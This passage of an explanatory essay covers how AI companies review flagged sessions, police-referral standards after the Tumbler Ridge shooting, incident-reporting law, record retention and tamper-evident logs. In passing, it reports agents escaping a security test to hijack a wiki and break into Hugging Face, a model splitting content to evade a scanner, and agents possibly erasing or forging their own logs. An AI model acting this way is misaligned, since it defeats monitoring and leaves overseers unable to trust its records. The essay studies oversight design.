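| Review | The session resembles a known kind of harm | A flag | A stranger reads a private conversation |
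| Hold | Serious harm could happen before a review ends | Specific grounds, even if harm is unlikely | Delay, sometimes lost work |
| Ban | The user broke a particular rule | More likely than not for a short suspension, highly probable for a permanent ban | Lost access and perhaps lost drafts |
| Police referral | Someone may be about to hurt a real person | Specific facts that point to a serious risk, weighed by trained staff | A police visit, or detention |

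OpenAI has been adding intermediate responses. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters story, the company will tell parents when it suspends their child's account for repeated talk of violence. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. A parent or friend can learn things a reviewer can't and is less frightening than a police officer, though telling a parent could do harm if the parent is the problem.

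A referral, in the bottom row of the table, may need a lower probability than a ban even though it can be worse for the user, because the two depend on different claims. A ban depends on what the user has already done, which the transcript usually contains, while a referral depends on what the user might do next. A reviewer could be 95% sure that someone broke the rules on violence and put the chance of a school shooting at 3%. That justifies a ban, and perhaps also a referral, because a 3% chance of a school shooting is very high.

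The source of the 3% matters because the police need something to check, such as a named building, a date and a photograph of a gun. A classifier's score doesn't provide that, so it shouldn't be enough by itself, however well calibrated it is.

### Where the comparison with the law fails

Courts also require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. In the United States, the police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which means specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch. Most civil lawsuits require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than not. To commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, the state needs clear and convincing evidence, which means that its claim is highly probable.

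These standards resemble the ones suggested for a hold, a short suspension and a permanent ban. But a court hears the accused before it decides, while a reviewer usually has only the transcript and hears from the user after the ban, if at all. The company also investigates and judges the case itself, and it has a reputation to protect. A finding of "more likely than not" therefore means less from a company's reviewer than from a judge.

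A referral to the police is closer to a tip than to a verdict. A private citizen can phone the police without meeting any particular standard of evidence, and the police must meet their own standard before they search a home or arrest anyone. This is a fair argument for letting companies refer cases on less than a 50% probability. But it assumes that the police will check the tip properly, and they may give more weight to a warning from a large AI company than to one from a neighbour.

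### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI does not dispute that it had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. Accounts differ on what its staff recommended and who overruled them.

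OpenAI's version comes mainly from a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister by O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account of hers that its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported it to the police.

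The user may have gone unreported because the test required an "imminent" threat. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer could have applied the test correctly in June and still not reported a future attacker. Before the shooting, Gizmodo had described a similar test, under which reviewers could report a user they judged an imminent threat to others.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation based on people familiar with the matter. According to the investigation, Van Rootselaar described gun violence over several days, and employees who took this as a sign of real danger wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Sources differ on how many employees were involved. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs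 refer to two who reviewed the account, while a victim's mother quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) puts the number at 12. Both could be right if two people reviewed the account and others joined the debate.

In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the chats. It reported that the banned account had discussed an attack on a well-known real shopping mall, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, a Canadian Press story published by Narcity. If so, the chats available to OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 included a possible target, though not the eventual one.

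The court allegations go further than the press reports. Seven families sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on September 2. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the later plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, of overruling investigators who had found a credible threat to real people. They allege Lehane's part "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and said that neither politics nor public relations played any role. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

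British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit on September 21. They accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product, and they want the company to pay towards a new school. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes their claim that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The province relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers for what happened inside OpenAI, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The suit and the press reports are therefore not independent sources for the staff dispute.

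The province also disputes OpenAI's appeal to privacy. Tom's Hardware notes that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 for users outside the EU and the US allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require OpenAI to do so.

In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that California's requirement that psychotherapists protect people from dangerous patients doesn't apply, because neither ChatGPT nor the company is a licensed therapist. It also says the user never mentioned the school in more than 10,000 messages. That helps OpenAI against the claim that it could have foreseen this particular attack, but it is a weaker defence of the decision not to refer the user to the police, who could have investigated someone who had named a different target. No court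 has yet ruled on these claims, and the judge has set a hearing for December 17 on OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia.

### How OpenAI changed its standard

In its April post on community safety, OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Harrison Dupré points out in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the post appeared a day before the families' suits became public and did not mention the shooting.

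O'Leary had already described the change in nearly the same words in February, before the post, and wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". She added that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a separate reform, regular checks on the thresholds OpenAI's software uses to detect violence. The software had flagged this account, so a lower alert threshold would not have changed the outcome.

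When a company adopts a new standard, it has to decide what to do about old cases. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 10, rereading the accounts it had already banned might have led it to Van Rootselaar in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. By late September, his office said OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, but that it was too early to call the company's measures sufficient.

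### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports about 15 to 30 a year before the criteria changed. If both figures are right and count the same thing, the annual rate has risen at least 27-fold.

A looser standard probably explains much of that increase, but OpenAI may also have found more cases or gained more users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out:

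- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- the totals for earlier quarters
- the number of users or conversations behind them

Without the outcomes, nobody outside can tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and cited two news stories. One concerns a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in detention, and a court would have to establish whether he meant any of it. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI sent only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, for instance if they showed that he was using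 ChatGPT to write a story or that the chatbot had introduced the violent ideas.

The man left detention on August 13, so his 54 days began around June 20. OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter started, and he can't be one of the 200.

The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. It hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or referral outcomes.

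### Reports that content triggers

Child sexual abuse material falls under a different kind of rule, Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code. It requires online providers that actually know of facts indicating an apparent violation to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The violation only has to be apparent, so a provider doesn't have to prove a crime or work out what the user intends to do next. Providers don't have to search for such material, but they can face a large fine if they knowingly and wilfully fail to report it. Separate rules cover how long they must preserve what they report.

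Two careful reviewers are more likely to disagree about violent messages than about an image, because they have to predict what the writer will do rather than judge what the image shows. Even where children are concerned, the same law requires a provider to report an apparent violation but lets it choose whether to report one that someone seems to be planning.

OpenAI sent the national centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. That is roughly 300 for each police referral in the third quarter, but the comparison is weak evidence of how common either danger is. The two figures cover different months and count different things. OpenAI explains in its report for early 2025 that it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that it counts supplementary reports. The centre also reviews the reports before it passes them to the police. The gap is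 probably mainly due to the reporting rules, since one image can trigger a report, while a violent message usually leads to a referral only after a judgement about what may happen.

In the second half of 2025, police made 10 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one.

A duty to report every violent threat would make referrals more like abuse reports. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies should have to report violent threats. Canada's Bill C-34, which is not yet law, is milder. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describes duties to lower the risk of harmful output and to have protocols for crises that involve violence or self-harm. A threat is also harder to define than an abuse image. "I'll kill him if he's late again" is usually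 a joke, and a database of fingerprints can't show whether the speaker means it.

### Should companies refer more cases?

Supporters of a lower standard start from the severity of a missed attack. By the cost rule for thresholds, if an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, a company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. But that assumes the police would always prevent the attack. If C is the cost of a mistaken visit, H the harm of an attack and q the chance that a referral prevents it, the rule becomes

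refer when p > C ÷ (C + q × H)

If a report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and it is hard to say whether police attention in June would have lasted until February. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, supports stronger regulation but warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the attack. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of saving eight people justifies many wasted police visits.

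Real attacks are rare, which counts against a lower standard of evidence. In April, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) listed three publicly known cases since 2025 besides Tumbler Ridge, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The number of dangerous users is certainly higher, because most violence is not a mass attack and some plots never become public. In a hypothetical example, staff review 10,000 violent conversations in a year, and 10 of the users will attack someone unless the police intervene.

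| Cases referred | Future attackers referred | Mistaken referrals | Extra mistaken referrals per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 28 | 14 |
| 500 | 8 | 492 | about 77 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | about 4,750 |

Most referrals are mistaken under every standard, so a majority of mistakes doesn't by itself show that a standard is too low. Standards should be compared by how many more mistaken referrals it takes to reach one more attacker. In this example, moving from 30 referrals to 500 seems well worth it, but referring everyone would give the police far too many useless tips. The best standard depends on how well reviewers can put the worst cases first, which nobody has measured for violent chats.

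The harm from a mistaken referral also varies widely. The distress of an unannounced police visit, which OpenAI gave as a reason for restraint, is serious but usually brief. In a country where the police are violent, or where a tip can lead straight to detention, the same referral could ruin someone's life. A company should therefore require stronger evidence when it has reason to expect a harsh response. It should also send enough context, including the model's replies, for the police to judge the tip themselves.

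Another objection is that people will stop speaking freely. Someone with violent thoughts might no longer mention them to a chatbot that could have steered them towards help, and a novelist might avoid a dark subject. This is plausible, but there are no good measurements of how large the effect would be at different standards of evidence, and most users may not notice a few hundred referrals a year. OpenAI is making a separate free-speech argument in court. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the company wants conversations with AI to have the same constitutional protection as books and video games. That would limit what others can sue it for, but would not stop it from calling the police.

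Hindsight makes the June decision look easier than it was. Mint describes another case that OpenAI's leaders chose not to refer, in which a Texas teenager role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. This looks at least as alarming as what is publicly known about Van Rootselaar's first account, yet employees know of no violence by him since. Any standard that required referring her would probably have required referring him too. Leaving him alone may still have been wrong, because a gun and a map of the school are good grounds for a police visit even if nothing would have happened in nine cases out of ten.

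O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the June account today has the same weakness, because it came after the shooting. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't know the outcomes would judge that account's messages mixed in with old cases that ended harmlessly.

The old requirement seems too strict. People who plan violence don't reliably tell a chatbot where and when, and "imminent" excludes someone who is still months from acting. Requiring specific, checkable facts would be less strict without sending every disturbing conversation to the police.

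### The user who may be writing fiction

The invented chatbot user who describes violent scenes over several days without mentioning a novel has given OpenAI enough reason to open a review. A hold would achieve little, because the scenes do no immediate harm and ChatGPT can refuse if the user asks for practical instructions. A ban requires a broken rule, and the user would break one by asking for help with a real attack but not by describing violence.

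Whether to call the police depends on facts that connect the scenes to the real world. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users with scenes like these is planning an attack, and that half of those planners, but only 1% of the others, mention a real building they have visited. Mentioning such a visit makes a user about 50 times as likely to be a planner, raising the probability from 0.01% to about 0.5%. A second fact of equal weight, such as a photograph of the user's own gun, would raise it to about 20%.

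The second step works only if the two facts are independent. A careful novelist who visits a real building will probably also look up its opening hours, so the lookup adds little evidence beyond the visit. Reviewers who only count warning signs will overestimate how dangerous thorough writers are.

If the risk of an attack were 20%, a company would have good reason to call the police, even if the user had broken no rule that justifies a ban. A ban alone would be a poor response to that much risk, because a would-be attacker would know they had been noticed and could open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

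A user's claim that a violent scenario is fiction should hardly matter either way. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar, on her second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction, but real novelists also describe their work that way. A manuscript is much better evidence. A user suspended for a day can send one in, but a user whom the company has reported to the police may not get the chance until officers arrive.

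### What standard suits an agent

An agent has no legal rights that a pause could violate, so a company doesn't need to prove anything against it before stopping it. The evidence required should depend on what the user stands to lose.

That loss depends heavily on how the system stops the agent. Suppose a suspicious command could do $10,000 of damage. If the system can save the agent's work and resume later, a mistaken pause might cost the user $20 in delay, and the cost rule favours pausing when the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. If stopping destroys an overnight run worth $500, the threshold is nearly 5%. A company that makes its pauses easier to undo can therefore act on weaker evidence without treating its users any worse.

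Permanent steps require more evidence. Before ending a run, someone should check whether the user asked for the action, which is often quick to answer clearly. Before withdrawing a model from every user, a company should normally have evidence of a pattern across several sessions, as OpenAI had when it paused its internal model, or of one incident so severe that the company can't risk a second.

Evidence against an agent is not evidence against its user. If an agent deletes a shared database, reviewers may be certain from the log that it did so but unable to tell whether the programmer wanted it to. The company can stop the agent at once on the basis of that log. To ban the programmer, it needs to show, with evidence as strong as for any other ban, that the programmer asked for the deletion and had no right to.

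## What records must be kept

A company needs to keep the evidence behind a ban to be able to show that the evidence justified it. The case record serves this purpose. It contains the preserved session, the flag, the reviewer's reasons and the final decision, and is distinct from a raw log or an incident report.

Software writes a raw log automatically while a system runs. The log covers every session and contains no judgement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists the usual contents as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from how people exercised oversight. For example, a log might show that a user approved a command at 14:06, but not the description of it in the on-screen prompt.

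An incident report is an account of harm that a company writes for outsiders, usually an authority. It can cover many sessions, including some that no monitor flagged. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes agents that broke out and took over a wiki. Outside researchers discovered the incident, which all the monitoring in place had missed. Without flags to start from, OpenAI presumably had to reconstruct what happened from its raw logs.

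### What a later reader needs

Someone may have to decide the branch case again a year later, for an appeal or an audit. The invented example record below assumes that the delete command ran and that a monitor that reviews whole sessions then flagged it.

| Entry | Specimen | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full session | The request to "clean up old branches", all 14 of the agent's messages and commands, and every result | A summary could omit the pattern the agent used to pick branches |
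| State before and after | 31 remote branches before, 19 after; the name and last saved version of each of the 12 deleted | It shows the damage and helps the team restore the branches |
| Versions | The agent's model, the monitor's model and the monitor's rules on that day | A newer monitor might score the session differently |
| Flag | Score 0.91, threshold 0.80, at 14:06, on the delete command | It shows whether the monitor followed the policy of the time |
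| Hold | Session paused at 14:07, resumed at 15:20 | It shows that the pause came too late, and how long the user waited |
| What the reviewer saw | The full session and the user's answer, "just the local ones"; the score only after a first opinion | A wrong decision may have been reasonable on the information available |
| Reasons | The request did not mention remote branches and the user had not meant them; three of the 12 held work that existed nowhere else | An appeal can test each reason |
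| Disposition | Flag correct; session released with remote deletion blocked; no action against the user | It shows what happened to the user as well as to the agent |
| Appeal or correction | No appeal; nine days later, the reviewer noted that the team had restored all 12 branches | Later facts sit beside the original decision without replacing it |

The record should include the threshold because companies change it. If a company later raised it to 0.95, someone who saw only a score below that would wonder why the monitor had flagged the session. Companies also retire old models, so the record should include the monitor's full output as well as its version number, in case nobody can run that monitor again.

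A record about possible misuse needs more of the user's history, including earlier warnings and anything else the reviewer consulted. It should also contain the model's replies. The lawyer for the farmer in Brazil says OpenAI left out the replies when it passed on the farmer's messages.

Software can fill in most of the entries for the flags that Anthropic's internal monitors raise. Nobody could write a page of reasons for every flag, but people read about 50 transcripts a week, and writing a reason for each of those would take little extra time.

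### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some safety components of regulated products. A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. Article 12 requires automatic logging, Articles 19 and 26 say how long providers and deployers must keep the logs, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26.

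Two other EU laws protect users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers explanations and complaints, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. The federal law on reporting child abuse material, Section 2258A, also requires companies to preserve what they report.

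| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | Deadline or period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs | Providers of high-risk systems | Offering such a system | Throughout the system's life | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19: keeping logs | Providers of high-risk systems | Control of the logs | At least six months | Same dates |
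| AI Act, Article 26: keeping logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | Control of the logs | At least six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73: incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2, 2026, with a complication described below |
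| DSA, Article 17: statement of reasons | Services that store users' content | Restricting content or an account because the content is illegal or breaks the terms | By the time the restriction starts | February 17, 2024 |
| DSA, Article 20: complaints | Online platforms, except small ones | A user contests such a decision | Users have at least six months to complain; the platform must answer in a timely way | February 17, 2024 |
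| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | Organisations that make decisions about people | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | One month to answer a request, with a possible two-month extension | May 25, 2018 |
| SB 53: incident reports | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
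| RAISE Act: incident reports | Large developers of frontier models | A serious safety incident | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Section 2258A: preservation | Online providers | Reporting apparent child abuse material to the national centre | One year | May 2024 for the one-year period |

None of these laws requires a company to keep a case record simply because a monitor raised a flag.

### Where the AI Act stops

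The Act doesn't treat a chatbot or coding agent as high-risk just because someone could misuse it, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 will not apply to ordinary review of chats or coding sessions, even after the new dates. They could apply if a company used the same model to rank job applicants. They could also apply to a monitor that an employer uses to evaluate how its workers behave, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

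Even where Article 12 applies, it mostly lets the provider decide what to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Logs for this use must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result, but they don't have to include the reviewers' reasons.

The Omnibus left Article 73's start date at August 2, 2026, but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 seems to cover no systems. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will mostly be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

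Under Article 26, deployers that identify a serious incident must also immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider can send an incomplete report at first and add the rest later. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered a draft form for these reports that September.

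Under Article 73, a provider that has reported an incident must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Retraining a faulty model immediately could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, though keeping an unchanged copy would probably avoid this.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to have to report under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes the article's requirement to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. The firm adds that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,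 five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code also asks companies to keep their documentation for at least five years.

It is less clear how the AI Act applies to unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it had never released. The Next Web points out that Article 55 of the Act applies once a model is on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test and affects real systems.

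OpenAI told the European regulators about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that the agents ran on two models, only one of which was unreleased. A company would have a better argument for not reporting a website break-in if only an unreleased model had carried it out.

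### Where the other laws stop

California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

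A break-in that injures nobody may go unreported in California. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, though with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law would require a company to report an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's, because a user's violent messages are not the kind of incident either law covers.

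The DSA comes much closer to ordinary reviews. When a service suspends an account over what a user wrote, its statement of reasons must give these details:

- the facts behind the decision
- the law or contract term the user broke
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- how the user can challenge it

A company does not have to issue a statement when it dismisses a flag. It normally does not have to issue one when it blocks an agent's command either, because it is restricting the agent rather than something the user posted.

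Article 20 is narrower still, covering platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as a catalogue of customised chatbots. A private chat doesn't obviously count. Where Article 20 applies, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software alone can't make them.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 might cover a ban made by software alone if it takes away an account that a programmer needs for work, but probably not if someone only used the chatbot for recipes.

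Article 22 may still apply to a company whose human reviewer always agrees with the software. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a monitor's score could count as the decision if reviewers follow it almost automatically. A case record that shows what the reviewer read and why they agreed would help the company prove that a person made the decision.

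The American preservation rule applies only when a company reports apparent child abuse material. The company must then keep the contents of the report for a year, along with other reasonably accessible files that give context. If a reviewer decides that a parent's bath photo is innocent and files no report, the rule doesn't require the company to keep anything.

### How banks report suspicious customers

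Banks have watched customers for signs of crime for decades, and US banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Under one common trigger, a bank must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed it to avoid other reporting rules. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, explains that a transaction near the $10,000 limit for cash reports does not require a suspicious activity report without such a suspicion.

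Splitting a large cash sum into small deposits to stay under that limit is a crime called structuring. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar when it broke up the material a scanner was looking for. In both cases each step looks harmless on its own, so someone has to examine the whole pattern.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. AI companies have no comparable deadline for reporting a violent user to the police. Sixty days would be far too long when an attack is imminent, but a fixed limit might help with cases that move slowly through several layers of staff.

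FinCEN does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, but has encouraged it since 2006. The 2025 guidance adds that a short statement is enough in most cases. The guidance followed a wider effort to reduce work of little value, which a Treasury official describes in FinCEN's announcement (2025). Banks also don't have to review a customer separately after filing, as long as their general monitoring is reasonably designed to find further suspicious activity.

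The rule on undocumented decisions is a poor model for AI companies. The central dispute over Tumbler Ridge concerns a decision not to refer. A dated note giving names and the reasons for that decision would settle much of the dispute and show what staff thought before anyone knew about the attack.

Notes take time to write, and a company may fear that plaintiffs will use them in court, so there are reasons to keep them short. A reasonable compromise would be to write one sentence for an obvious false alarm and full reasons whenever a reviewer recommends a referral and someone else rejects it. Rejected referrals should be few, and they are the cases a court or regulator is most likely to reopen.

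### How long to keep private conversations

A preserved session can contain someone's medical worries or a company's unpublished code. If only 2% of the sessions a monitor flags are harmful, keeping them all means storing 49 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

Developers keep records for quite different periods. According to its privacy pages in 2025, Anthropic kept the text of chats for up to two years if its systems flagged them as breaking the usage policy, and kept the classifier scores for up to seven years. According to its documentation that year, OpenAI kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI also said that it removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

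Under Anthropic's retention periods, a score can be kept for five years after the conversation is deleted. Someone looking at the account in year four could see that a classifier once rated a chat as dangerous, but could not check whether the rating was right. A score is weak evidence without its session, and a company should be reluctant to count it against a user.

Thirty days can be too short for other reasons. Where the DSA's complaint rules apply, a user can still appeal five months after a suspension, so the company needs to keep the session for at least that long. If OpenAI had erased the Tumbler Ridge chats a month after the ban, it could not have re-examined its decision after the attack or given them to the police as evidence.

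Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts or the model's answers. A monitor can still block a request while the model is handling it, but a reviewer at the provider can't read the session later. The customer may have its own logs, though a customer who is misusing the model has a strong reason not to keep them. OpenAI's 2025 documentation made an exception to zero retention for images that a scanner flags as possible child abuse, and Anthropic still kept classifier results under these contracts.

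Deletion requests raise the same conflict. The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. If a banned user had their session erased and then appealed, the reviewer would have nothing to read. The company could warn the user about this and offer to keep the session only until the appeal ends.

Courts and regulators can also overrule a deletion policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep outputs it would otherwise delete, including many from chats that users had erased. The order stopped applying to new data in September. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data the Office needs to check compliance with the AI Act. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it could apply to ordinary ChatGPT or Claude sessions,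 but only if the Office issues an order.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different cases for different periods. It could delete the text of obvious false alarms after a few weeks, keep a session that led to a ban until the appeal deadline has passed, and keep referrals longer. Deleting dismissed flags early makes mistaken dismissals harder to find, because some are discovered only months later. Keeping a small random sample of dismissed flags, with strict limits on who can read it, would preserve some chance of finding those mistakes.

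### How to make tampering visible

A case record is worth little if someone can rewrite it after an attack or a lawsuit. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, and in a chain each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

In a toy version, a number stands for the text of each entry. Each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

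| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 45 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Delete command | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| Monitor's flag | 83 | 86 | 93 |

Changing the command also changes the fingerprint of the flag that follows it. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 93 instead of the logged 86, and so knows that someone altered an entry. The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing the last number from 83 to 76 brings the final fingerprint back to 86. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

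Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. They could also delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks consistent. To expose either change, the company can send the newest fingerprint to an outside party every hour. An altered chain would not match the outside copy, although changes to entries from the past hour could go unnoticed.

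The chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the company fixed their fingerprints, not that they were true or that the software logged everything that happened.

The usual way to delete private data without breaking a hash chain is to keep each conversation outside the chain and put only its fingerprint in. If the chain contained the text itself, an auditor couldn't recalculate the fingerprint after the text was deleted. The company should also mix a random secret value into each conversation before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and check whether the fingerprints match.

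An agent should not be able to write to its own log. A misaligned agent could erase the record of a delete command it ran, or add a line in which the user approves the command, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make an honest agent do the same. An agent asked to free up disk space might also delete old log files without any bad intent. A hash chain doesn't help if the agent writes the entries itself, because the chain would preserve false entries too.

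The program that carries out the agent's commands should write the log and send each entry to a separate machine. The agent should have no password for that machine, so its actions can add entries but not change or delete them. Claude Code also saves session transcripts on the user's own computer. These are convenient for the programmer, but they are weaker evidence than a copy stored elsewhere because an agent running under the same user account may be able to change them. The log should also keep the agent's explanations of its actions, but as claims. If the agent wrote "the user approved this", a reviewer should look for the approval in the user's own messages.

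## What the correct verdict on a session would be

A reviewer can have a complete, untampered record and still not know whether the monitor was right. To test a monitor, a company needs to establish the correct verdict on each case, called the ground truth, independently of that monitor, because a monitor graded against its own flags would always get a perfect score.

Deciding whether a session was "harmful" means answering four questions, which usually get harder in this order. The last column uses the invented record of the branch case, in which the agent deleted 12 remote branches.

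| Question | Evidence that could settle it | The branch case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Logs the agent can't change; the state of the system before and after | The agent deleted 12 remote branches |
| Was it authorised? | The user's words, written rules, the user's answer when asked | Depends on what "clean up old branches" covers |
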